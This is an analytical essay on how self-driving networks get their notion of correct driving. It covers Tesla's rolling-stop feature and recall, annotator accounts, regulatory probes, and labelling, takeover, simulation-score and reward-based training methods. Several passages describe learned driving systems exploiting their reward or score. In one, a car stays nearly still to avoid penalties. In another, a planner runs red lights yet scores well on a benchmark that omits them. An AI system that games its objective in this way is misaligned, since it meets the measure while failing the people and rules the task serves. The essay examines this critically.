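Tesla once wrote such an exception into its software. From October 2020, customers testing FSD could turn on a feature that let the car pass through some all-way stops without stopping. According to Tesla's recall filing of January 2022, the car had to be moving at no more than 5.6 mph (9 km/h), and every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. The car also had to have a clear enough view and detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

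NHTSA objected that failing to stop could increase the risk of a crash. Tesla recalled 53,822 vehicles and disabled the feature with a software update. Tesla said it knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature.

The feature had little to do with surprising other people, because it worked only when the car detected almost nobody nearby, except perhaps a driver behind. Its main benefit was a smoother and slightly quicker ride. Its defenders could fairly argue that cameras can watch every direction at once, while a human driver needs to stop to look properly. At 9 km/h, a driver who takes three seconds to look both ways travels 7.5 metres. But cameras can miss a cyclist behind a parked van, and pedestrians often take a full stop as a sign that the driver has seen them.

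The recall also supports the claim that written rules are easier to check. Because Tesla had programmed the feature, it could tell the regulator the exact speed and conditions, then disable it. NHTSA acted even though drivers were responsible for their cars and there were no known injuries.

That is harder when the behaviour comes from training examples. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) describes how Tesla built a planner that learned from customers' driving. By early 2023 it had analysed 10 million frames of video. Human labellers graded the clips, and those with good grades became training data. Musk told the labellers to look for what "a five-star Uber driver" would do. They rated existing driving and did not prescribe new actions, but their standard still determined what the network learned.

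Drivers with five-star ratings do not necessarily obey traffic law. Passengers reward a smooth ride, and few would take off a star because the driver rolled through a stop sign at walking pace. Musk said during a livestreamed drive in August 2023 that hardly any human drivers stop completely, and that Tesla had to search its recordings for those who did. If so, Tesla put the law ahead of common practice by choosing training clips instead of changing code. This account comes from Musk, and Tesla has published neither the clips nor the results of the search.

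An outsider could find the exception in the programmed feature by reading its conditions. If the car learned the exception from selected clips, an engineer would have to test the car at many stop signs to find it, including some where a driver would be tempted to roll through.

### What Tesla's annotators say they were told

In September 2024 Business Insider reported on interviews with 17 current and former Tesla workers who labelled video for Autopilot, Tesla's standard driver-assistance system. Seven said Tesla sometimes seemed relaxed about road rules, according to a passage quoted in Jalopnik's *Tesla Workers Trained Autopilot To Ignore Road Signs*. Some said they were told to ignore "No Turn on Red" and "No U-Turn" signs. One former worker called this "a driver-first mentality".

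InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore 'No Turn On Red' Signs* quotes a former worker who said the aim was for the system to "drive like a human would, not a robot that's just following the rules". This argument for common practice is a poor fit for "No Turn on Red" because cities often put up these signs where drivers have a bad view or many people cross on foot. A driver who turns anyway may surprise the people the sign is there to protect.

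The effect of ignoring the signs depends on how annotators did it. If they left the sign out of the object labels, a hand-written planner would have no information that the turn was forbidden, while an end-to-end network might not be affected. If they accepted clips of illegal turns as good driving, a network could learn to copy them. If they marked the turn as the right action, they were prescribing an illegal action. The quoted passage says only that workers would not train the system to adhere to the signs, which fits more than one of these practices.

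Innocent explanations are also possible. Some signs apply only at certain hours, and a project about lane markings doesn't need turn restrictions. The interviews included former workers, so some of the instructions may be older than Tesla's switch to end-to-end driving. Still, seven out of 17 people gained a similar impression, which is worth taking seriously, especially since some of them named the same signs. The written instructions would show which explanation is right, but Tesla has not published them.

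The working conditions in these accounts help explain why annotators would find it hard to make their own exceptions or challenge the ones they were given. Futurism puts their pay at about $20 an hour. Workers told Business Insider that cameras watched them and that software tracked their speed and keystrokes. Some had heard that they could lose their jobs for falling five minutes short of a daily minimum, which was five to seven hours depending on the role. One described spending months labelling only lane lines and kerbs. A single workflow could contain clips from any number of countries, so annotators had to keep switching between road rules. Someone under this pressure has little reason to check whether an instruction is lawful in the country shown.

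For a longer investigation published on 28 May, Reuters (2026) interviewed nine former labellers and a former self-driving engineer at Tesla. Five of the former employees said FSD clips regularly showed speeding, and that engineers and others higher up treated it as a low priority. One said cars often exceeded limits by 20 to 30 mph after Tesla introduced a more aggressive "Mad Max" mode. Another reported a car doing 60 mph in a 25 mph zone.

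These speeds are far higher than the argument for matching traffic could justify. But the labellers' job was to review failures as well as good driving, so how often they saw something is weak evidence of how often it happened on the road. Tesla says customers have driven more than 6.5 billion miles with FSD. Even one serious failure per million miles would produce 6,500 incidents, enough to give the roughly 300 workers in Tesla's Utah office a grim impression of the system. Managers also controlled who saw which clips, so some workers may have missed the worst ones. Reuters did not view the videos, and Tesla did not respond to its detailed questions.

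The low priority is more revealing than the clips because the people in charge chose it. Four former employees said that managers often started new labelling projects after news reports or social-media posts showed FSD making mistakes. Business Insider had earlier reported that workers were told to prioritise problems experienced by Musk and by people who post videos of their drives. A car that hesitates at a junction annoys its driver and makes an embarrassing video, while one that keeps up with speeding traffic may please its driver and attract no attention. A company could therefore drift towards common practice just by correcting other faults first, without ever telling annotators to ignore a speed limit.

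The labellers also described a disjointed workplace where priorities changed on orders from Musk and the engineers. Monotonous work and generally low pay led to constant turnover. New annotators are more likely to need a clear written rule and less likely to know why an odd exception exists.

Business Insider describes a labelling instruction and Reuters describes how cars drove, but neither report traces the driving to the instruction. The speeding in "Mad Max" mode might come from a deliberate setting and have nothing to do with annotators.

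### Violations on the road

NHTSA has been investigating FSD's violations of traffic law since October 2025. The opening document, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), covers about 2.9 million vehicles. It lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes or fires and 23 injuries. In most of the incidents, cars ran red lights or moved into oncoming lanes. In its December follow-up letter, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), the agency raised its count of complaints from 44 to 62. Electrek reported in March 2026 that this investigation was separate from one into FSD's performance in poor visibility. Reuters still listed the traffic-law investigation as active in May.

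Most of these violations are hard to attribute to annotators who were told to ignore signs, because driving through a red light into cross traffic is not a custom that other drivers expect. Some of the cars stopped completely at the light and then set off while it was still red. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. A repeated failure at one place looks more like a systematic error, such as reading the signal for another lane, than a decision to make the car drive like a human.

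In its investigation, NHTSA asked Tesla how consistently FSD obeys traffic law, how it recognises signals and signs, and what changes the company has made. The agency did not specifically mention annotators or their guidelines, but it defines the system to include the data that contribute to its operation, so Tesla might have to describe labelling changes if they relate to the violations.

A Belgian test is more relevant because it concerns rules that human drivers often break. Johanna.be, which campaigns for pedestrian and cyclist safety, drove a Tesla with FSD for about 400 km over three days in July 2026. Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026) reported the results in September. Landymore (2026), in *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists*, added figures in November. FSD averaged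 44 km/h in 55% of the 30 km/h zones tested.

That difference matters in a residential street. If two cars start braking at the same point, both at 6 m/s², one from 30 km/h and the other from 44 km/h, the faster car is still doing about 32 km/h where the slower one stops.

The screen showed the wrong limit in 90% of the zones, often 50 km/h, even though it had also shown that the car recognised the 30 km/h sign. This makes the cause of the speeding hard to determine. The network may have learned from drivers who exceed low limits, or the software may have failed to apply the sign's limit to the rest of the zone. In the second case, FSD was using the wrong limit rather than following common practice, and correcting the limit would fix the problem. A network that had learned to speed might continue to do so even with the right limit on the screen.

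FSD also tried to overtake cyclists on cycle streets, where Belgian law forbids it, and the driver had to abort the manoeuvre several times. It did not show the correct speed limit on any of the six cycle streets tested. A network trained mostly on American driving would have few or no examples of streets with this overtaking rule in its training data. The testers found the car otherwise cautious and courteous around pedestrians and cyclists, and it often gave way to them before it had to. A network may easily learn such behaviour from careful drivers anywhere, but it needs local examples or an explicit rule to follow a local prohibition.

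Three days of testing by a campaign group can't establish how FSD drives across Europe. The published accounts don't give the speed of the surrounding traffic, so Tesla's claim that FSD matches other cars could be true in the same zones. If so, the Belgian result would show the downside of matching them.

A spokesperson for the Flemish transport ministry said the driver "remains 100% responsible" and must step in if FSD fails to apply a rule correctly. But a driver who trusts the screen would think 44 km/h was well within the limit. Johanna.be compared the display to a passenger who keeps assuring the driver that the limit is 50 km/h.

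Tesla's own tests on fixed routes in six European cities look much better. The car passed at 649 of 652 school zones and 2,516 of 2,707 stop signs (92.9%), though the stop-sign rate was the second lowest of the 24 types of situation. Tesla's definition of a pass includes obeying traffic law, but Tesla counts a failure only when the safety driver takes over, so the results depend partly on the safety drivers' own view of law and custom. A driver who is used to rolling through stop signs might let the car do the same, and that would count as a pass.

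Similar judgements enter the training data through the instructions given to drivers. Trained operators have driven nearly two million miles in Europe to provide what Tesla calls "Golden Manual" data for its network. If the company told them to obey every speed limit, their recorded actions would teach the network to follow the law without anyone labelling a clip. If it told them to keep up with traffic, the network would learn common practice instead. Tesla doesn't publish the operators' instructions.

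### Asking for facts or for a verdict

A team that bases its labels on traffic law still has to choose what to ask annotators. It could ask whether there was a stop sign and whether the car's speed reached zero, then infer from the answers whether the driver broke the rule. Or it could ask directly whether the driver broke the rule. People may answer these two kinds of question differently, so the choice could change the label.

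Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Judging Facts, Judging Norms* with photographs of clothing, meals and dogs, and comments from online forums. One group answered factual questions, such as whether a dog looked aggressive. Another group saw a rule, such as a ban on aggressive dogs in a block of flats, and judged whether each item broke it. If the two questions were equivalent, a dog that the first group described as aggressive would also break the ban according to the second.

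People were more lenient when they judged whether the rule was broken than when they labeled the facts. The average gap between the factual labels and the verdicts ranged from 8% for the clothing to 20% for the dogs. Models trained on factual labels were more likely than those trained on verdicts to predict a violation where people who had been shown the rule saw none, and they did worst on items that people disagreed about.

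The study doesn't show that the lenient verdicts were right. People who know that their answer may get someone into trouble might consider the circumstances more carefully, or they might just be reluctant to accuse anyone. A fair human verdict may be what the model should reproduce for a school dress code, but the law requires a full stop at a stop sign, so a lenient verdict there is wrong.

When lawful driving is rare, slightly lenient annotators could select more violations than lawful examples. Suppose a company has 1,000 clips of drivers at stop signs, of whom 50 stop fully and 950 roll through, and it wants to train only on drivers who obeyed the law. If annotators record whether the speed reached zero and make no mistakes, the company keeps 50 clips, all showing full stops. If annotators instead judge whether each driver broke the rule, and excuse 10% of those who rolled through, it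 keeps 145 clips, 95 of which show rolling stops. A network that copies the most common action in those 145 clips will roll through stop signs.

The 10% is only an illustration. Balagopalan and colleagues did not study driving, and people may be less forgiving about a sign with a precise meaning than about whether a dog looks aggressive. Annotators asked for verdicts could also report more violations than those asked for facts, for example if a clip ends in a near miss and they judge the driver more harshly because of it. In the parked truck example, verdicts might be more accurate than labels based on simple facts. If an annotator records only that the car crossed a solid line, that will count as a violation, but an annotator who knows the exception can recognise that the manoeuvre was legal.

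The study also didn't ask which action to prescribe, and judging the driver doesn't settle that question. An annotator might excuse a driver who did 60 in a 55 zone and still want a self-driving car to keep to 55, or might call the speed illegal and prescribe it anyway because traffic was moving that fast.

Teams can ask annotators to record the facts, the legal verdict and the prescribed action separately. For the rolling stop, an annotator would record that the speed never reached zero, that this was illegal, and what the car should have done. If the prescribed action is "continue", a reviewer can see that it conflicts with the law and search for every such case. A reviewer who saw only a "continue" label could not tell whether the annotator missed the sign, thought a rolling stop was legal, or had been told to allow it.

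## What can replace actions set by hand

Annotators need a lot of paid time to give the facts, a legal verdict and an action for every clip, so developers have good reason to look for other labels. *TerraTransfer* (2026) notes that most end-to-end systems learn mainly from recorded human driving. A Xiaomi team's *DriveZero* system equalled a human driver's score on one benchmark without copying any human trajectories. These systems show that a network can learn to drive without hand-set actions. People still define good driving by choosing data, setting thresholds or writing formulas, and one such choice can affect thousands of scenes.

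### Choosing whose driving to copy

Recorded actions take almost no effort to collect, so most of the human work goes into selecting them. Tesla had people grade clips, while other teams leave the first selection to software. *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to score more than 100,000 clips from 1 to 10 for difficulty. Experts saw only the clips that scored 5 or more, and confirmed 81.72% of them as rare and significant events.

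The model was instructed to give a clip a low score if a hazard did not change how the car drove. This keeps out thousands of clips in which a dog sits harmlessly on the pavement. But if the car should have slowed for the dog and didn't, the clip also gets a low score, and an expert might never see it.

### Computing the action from the car's motion

Software can turn recorded speed and position into named actions such as "brake" or "turn left", but someone has to define each action. In *Data Limitations for Modeling Top-Down Effects on Drivers' Attention*, a paper on where drivers look, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2024) counted a car as braking if it slowed by at least 0.4 m/s², a very gentle rate at which a car travelling at 50 km/h would take 35 seconds to stop. They labelled all turns and lane changes by hand because the GPS and heading data were too poor. In one recording, the vehicle data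 lagged almost a minute behind the video. In *Towards Trustworthy Automated Driving through Qualitative Scene Understanding and Explanations*, Belmecheri, Gotlieb and colleagues (2024) also used thresholds to extract actions and called the method approximate.

A much larger attempt appeared in November 2026. Bao, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Fine-Grained Ego-Vehicle Action Recognition from Driving Video*, combined seven public datasets into 86,624 short segments from 26 countries. Their formula compares the car's average speed in the first and last second of a segment:

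- If the speed never reaches 0.3 m/s, the car is "stationary".
- If the car begins below 0.3 m/s and ends at 5 km/h or more, it is "starting". The reverse is "stopping".
- If the speed rises or falls by at least 10 km/h, the car is "accelerating" or "decelerating".
- Anything else is "cruising".

These definitions can give identical driving different labels. A car that slows steadily at 0.4 m/s² loses about 6 km/h between the first and last second of a five-second segment, which counts as cruising. In a ten-second segment it loses 13 km/h, which counts as decelerating. Kotseruba and Tsotsos would call both braking. The formula also leaves out the middle of the segment. If a driver approaches a stop sign at 20 km/h, stops completely and is back at 20 km/h by the end of the segment, the label is "cruising", the same as for a driver who rolled through.

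Sideways actions need more evidence to label. Bao and colleagues used detailed lane maps where they had them and written captions for another dataset. Without a map, the car's motion doesn't show whether it moved over within its lane or temporarily used the next one, so people watched the videos and corrected or removed unclear cases. Automatic checks removed another 1,747 segments in which the car's change of direction didn't fit the label.

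The result is useful for searching large amounts of footage, but it has few examples of rare actions. It contains 45,060 segments of driving straight ahead, 46 of merging right and 10 of nudging to the right to pass an obstacle. The labels also describe only what drivers did. A better threshold would distinguish rolling from stopping more accurately, but the labels still would not show whether the driver should have stopped.

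### Learning from drivers who take over

When a driver takes over from a self-driving system, the recording shows where the system went wrong and how the driver corrected it, so no annotator is needed. HG-DAgger used such corrections on a small scale. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used 11,162 takeovers from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai.

Drivers often take over late, so a network that copies the recording learns to react late. They also take over when the car's plan was fine, which can teach the network to avoid a good manoeuvre. Ren and colleagues try to correct both problems with software:

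1. They copy the driver's correction and start it 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 or 2.5 seconds earlier.
2. They add the car's own 32 planned trajectories and three random variations of each, in case the takeover was unnecessary or the earlier correction doesn't fit the road.
3. A second network, the scorer, ranks all these trajectories. It learns mainly to prefer those closest to the recorded driving. For the six seconds before a takeover, it also learns to rank the recorded trajectory below the alternatives.
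4. In those six seconds, the best alternative becomes the new training target if its score beats the recorded trajectory's by more than 0.1. Otherwise the recorded trajectory stays.

The team tested each version of the system in closed loop on 587 reconstructed scenes. The original system succeeded in 70.87% of them, and training it directly on the recorded takeovers raised this to 75.30%. Training it on the selected targets raised it to 81.60%, or 37 more scenes than training directly on the takeovers. Training directly on the takeovers also made the system slightly worse at handling cars that cut in and at passing obstacles when there was oncoming traffic, which fits the concern about poor corrections.

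Replacing fewer of the targets helped. In a separate comparison, the method replaced 34.39% of the targets before takeovers and succeeded in 81.39% of scenes. Without the six-second window and the 0.1 margin, it replaced 77.87% of those targets and succeeded in 79.36% of scenes.

The largest shifts seem to matter most. Success was 75.93% when corrections were shifted earlier by at most 1.5 seconds, and 81.48% when shifts of 2 and 2.5 seconds were added. But a car at 50 km/h covers 35 metres in 2.5 seconds, so a correction shifted that far may begin before the pedestrian who prompted it is visible. Xiaomi's labelling guideline forbids this kind of hindsight. The scorer uses only what the sensors have detected so far, which may help it reject such corrections. If some get through, the network could become too hesitant, and the test would probably not reveal it, because success mainly means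 avoiding collisions. The other vehicles in the test also replay their recorded movements, so they don't react to what the car does.

Takeovers, like the passes in Tesla's European tests, depend on what drivers tolerate. A driver who is happy to roll through stop signs won't correct the car when it does the same.

### Scoring alternatives in simulation

A recording contains one trajectory, though several others might have been as good or better. DriveSTA, the system that Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, presented in November, generates the others by bending the recorded path. The software chooses how far to move the end point, then applies a growing share of that offset along the way:

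b(r) = 6r⁵ − 15r⁴ + 10r³

Here r runs from 0 at the first recorded position, half a second ahead, to 1 at the last, four seconds ahead. If the end point moves 2 metres to the left, the car is 0.74 metres further left after two seconds and 1.26 metres further left after two and a half. Moving the end point forwards or backwards changes the speed instead.

A simulator then drives each path among the recorded traffic and scores it:

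score = C × D × (5P + 5T + 2K) / 12

C is the mark for avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault, D for staying on the drivable surface, P for progress, T for keeping a safe time gap before any collision, and K for comfort. Each mark is between 0 and 1, and the published scores are out of 100. A path with 0.8 for progress and 1 for everything else scores 91.7. If C is zero, the whole score is zero.

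For each scene, the team kept up to 32 clearly different paths as training targets, all of which scored at least 95 and passed further checks. This produced 2.61 million targets in 95,998 scenes. In 55.45% of those scenes, at least one alternative scored higher than the human driver.

When a driver scored below 95, the only reason was almost always lost progress, so the scores don't mean that people drove badly in over half the scenes. The formula has no term for stop signs, red lights or speed limits, so rolling through the empty crossroads can outscore a full stop by making more progress. Some human slowness is needless, and the DriveZero paper shows scenes in which drivers hesitated on a clear road. But the score can't reliably distinguish this hesitation from a stop that the law requires.

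The extra targets improved planning. Matching these targets to the network's proposals, with the other training losses unchanged, raised the network's average score from 93.78 to 94.42 on the NAVSIM benchmark, which uses the same formula. The full system scored 95.14, compared with 94.85 for ChainFlow-VLA, the planner it builds on.

HUGSIM, a closed-loop test in scenes reconstructed from real driving, provides stronger evidence because each decision changes what the car encounters next. After training on similar numbers of scenes, DriveSTA scored 44.0 and DriveZero 39.4. With more training data, DriveSTA scored 46.7 and DriveZero 46.6. Rao and colleagues trained each version only once and reported its best result on the NAVSIM benchmark, so small differences mean little.

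### Writing a reward

Reinforcement learning doesn't need an example trajectory at all. DriveZero's planner starts with random weights, drives in up to 196,608 simulated worlds at once, and learns whatever earns the most reward. Five times a second, it receives

r = h + (1 − d)(g + Q/110)

The penalty h is −1 for a collision, while leaving the road has a base penalty of −2 that varies with speed. The value of d is 1 if either event ends the run and 0 otherwise. The bonus g is 0.5, given once, when the car first comes within 1.5 metres of its goal. Q is the product of six scores for staying in lane, following the lane centre, avoiding the kerb, comfort, time to collision and keeping to the speed limit. For example, if two scores are 0.8 and the rest are 1, Q is 0.64. A run lasts at most 110 steps, or 22 seconds, so perfect driving throughout earns 1 point plus the bonus.

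Engineers chose all of these numbers and left red lights out of the main reward. When the DriveZero team added a red-light term in a separate experiment, violations fell from 3.88% to 2.03%. All six benchmark scores also fell, by 1.21 to 3.14 points, because the benchmark doesn't count red-light violations. A team that chose its reward by benchmark score alone would have dropped the term.

The system also still relies on human driving for its goals, which come from places the recorded driver later reached. If that driver waited at a red light, the goal may lie short of the stop line. This could help explain why the planner ran so few red lights even without a penalty for doing so.

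DriveZero's results are still the strongest argument for training without human examples. Its planner outscored the recorded drivers on all three sets of test scenes when other vehicles replayed their recorded movements. On the hardest set, it scored 89.97, compared with 85.96 for the drivers. The camera-only network that learned from this planner matched the human drivers' score of 94.8 on the NAVSIM benchmark, and scored 95.3 with extra simulated scenes.

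The DriveZero team also trained a smaller camera network on different sets of trajectories. Training on human trajectories gave a score of 93.92, and training on the planner's gave 93.61. The planner's trajectories gave a better score, 94.41, only when the team added ones to other destinations from the same starting points. The planner's main advantage as a source of labels was that it could provide trajectories for routes the recorded driver never took.

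Training the planner took about 21 hours on 96 graphics processors and covered a nominal 330 years of simulated driving. Once trained, it can be used to train other networks with less simulated driving. In *OPTED* (2026), a planner trained by reinforcement learning supplied the right actions for situations that another network got into, much as the expert does in DAgger. In one test, the second network needed about a thousandth as many practice drives as it would have with reinforcement learning. But the second network also learns any bad driving caused by faults in the first planner's reward.

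Rewards often produce behavior their authors did not intend. *DriveMind* (2025) compares several hand-written rewards. When the reward only punished mistakes, the car learned to avoid them by staying almost still. With large penalties for collisions, it drove comfortably but too cautiously. Under a third reward, which weighted collisions at 10, lane-keeping at 2, speed at 1 and steering at 0.5, the car often weaved within its lane.

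*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) warns that adding everything into a single reward number can rank outcomes differently than people would. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), researchers usually test only a few hand-written variants of the reward. Raters' scores can serve as the reward instead, as they did for Poutine, but that brings back human labelling.

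### Putting the action in code

Engineers can write the prescribed action directly into code as a rule. They can read the rule and change it for every stop sign at once without retraining a network, as Tesla did when it disabled its rolling-stop feature.

The rule still depends on object labels. If leaves hide the sign and the perception network misses it, the planner won't stop the car. A person also still has to decide which images meet a condition such as "when children are present".

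Rules also do worse in situations their writers did not foresee. IDM, a standard formula for following the car ahead, scored 75.60 on one set of scenes used in DriveZero, while DriveZero's planner scored 95.16. On the hardest set, IDM scored 56.15 and the planner scored 89.97. However, IDM mostly controls the gap to the next car, so it is a poor stand-in for a full set of traffic rules.

Ren and colleagues' takeover study offers a fairer comparison. They tried improving the training targets with a learned scorer and, separately, with fixed costs and constraints. The fixed costs and constraints worked slightly better than the scorer in scenes where the car met oncoming traffic, with 84.21% success against 82.46%, perhaps because the other vehicles' motion was fairly predictable. In unprotected left turns, where the car has to judge a gap in oncoming traffic, they gave no improvement over the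 original system's 42.55%, while the learned scorer reached 72.34%.

### Checking a model's draft

A vision-language model can also propose the action, which people then check. For nuReasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted labels for 20-second clips from four American cities. It chose one of nine speed actions, such as "gently come to a stop", and one of seven sideways actions, then explained the choice and graded some alternatives as safe, suboptimal or unsafe.

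One expert checked each draft and a second independently audited the result. They corrected mistakes and removed cases they could not resolve. Before corrections, the experts agreed with 84.69% of the driving decisions and 76.11% of the graded alternatives. This suggests that judging what else a driver could have done was harder for the model, though the two tasks also differ in how many mistakes are possible.

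The driving decisions mostly describe the recorded driving, although they look like prescriptions. The prompt required the model to treat the car's recorded path as the ground truth and to interpret any conflicting traffic signal in a way that justified that path. If the driver rolled through a stop sign, the model would have to choose an action that matched and find a reason for it. The graded alternatives are closer to prescribed actions, because they could include a full stop graded as safe.

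Reviewers may also accept a wrong draft because it sounds plausible, and an agreement rate doesn't measure how often this happens. The experts would agree with 84.69% of drafts if that share were right and they caught every mistake. They would agree with about the same share if only 75% were right and they caught 61% of the mistakes, but then almost 10% of all drafts would be wrong and still accepted. The second expert would catch some of these, but probably fewer if the same explanation convinced both experts.

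Huang and colleagues don't report how often this happened. They acknowledge that some of the model's bias may remain, and they have no explanations that people wrote independently to compare against.

 

The closest evidence comes from Penquitt and colleagues, who tested suggested object labels and found that their influence on labelers depended on the kind of object. For driving actions, a team could measure how much drafts influence experts by having some of them label a few hundred clips without seeing the draft, or by including drafts it knows to be wrong.

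Removing the unresolved cases has the same drawback as in DAAD-X, since it leaves out scenes on which competent people disagree.

Training a planner on all of nuReasoning's explanations raised its score from 64.98 to 73.09 and cut its average distance from the recorded path from 1.94 to 1.56 metres. The test was open-loop, and its score gave the most weight to similarity to the recorded path. Because a model drafted the explanations to fit that path, the test favours them.

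### How the substitutes compare

| Source of the action | Cost | Rare scenes | Correcting one wrong behaviour | Where people decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed actions | Paid time for every clip | Any scene that someone can find or create | Relabel the relevant clips and retrain | The guideline and each label |
| Recorded driving | Cheap to collect, but someone must select it | Only what drivers happened to meet | Find good examples, if there are any, and give them more weight | Whose driving to copy |
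| Labels computed from motion | Cheap once the rules exist, with some manual review | As rare as in the recordings | Change a threshold, which fixes the description but not the driving | Thresholds and definitions |
| Takeovers | Needs many supervised cars | Good for failures that drivers notice | Works if drivers regularly take over for that fault | When to take over, and how to choose new targets |
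| Simulation scores | Computing time | Variations on recorded scenes | Add a term to the formula, rescore and retrain | The formula and its weights |
| Reinforcement learning | A simulator and a lot of computing time | Whatever the simulator can reproduce | Change the reward, retrain and check for side effects | The reward, the goals and the simulated traffic |
| Rules in code | Engineers' time, plus object labels | Only cases the engineers foresaw | Edit the rule | The rule itself |
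| Model drafts | Running the model, plus expert review | Depends on how well the team finds such clips | Correct the labels or the prompt, then retrain | The prompt and the reviewers' decisions |

There is little reason to prescribe actions by hand for ordinary driving. Recordings already contain millions of examples of following a lane or slowing behind a queue, and people are poor at specifying exactly how hard to brake or steer. If a rule is precise and the car can reliably detect when it applies, writing it in code is better than creating thousands of labels.

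### Where prescribed actions are still useful

Prescribed actions are easier to justify when people can easily recognise what to do, engineers can't easily write a rule for it, and recordings contain few good examples. A police officer may wave the car through a red light, or a plastic bag may look like a rock. Whether a school-zone sign applies may depend on whether the children nearby are about to leave the playground. A few thousand well-chosen clips could cover many such cases.

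They are also useful when most drivers do the wrong thing. At the stop sign where only five of 100 drivers stopped completely, an annotator can label all 100 approaches "stop". Software can then calculate a smooth trajectory that ends at the line, so nobody has to estimate the braking by hand.

Actions set by hand may be most useful for testing. A planner trained on a simulation score that ignores red lights can run them and still do well on a benchmark that uses the same formula. Annotators who judge the scenes independently can catch this. A test set can also be small enough for several people to label every scene, as three people did for the 1,768 original images in CoLT-Drive.
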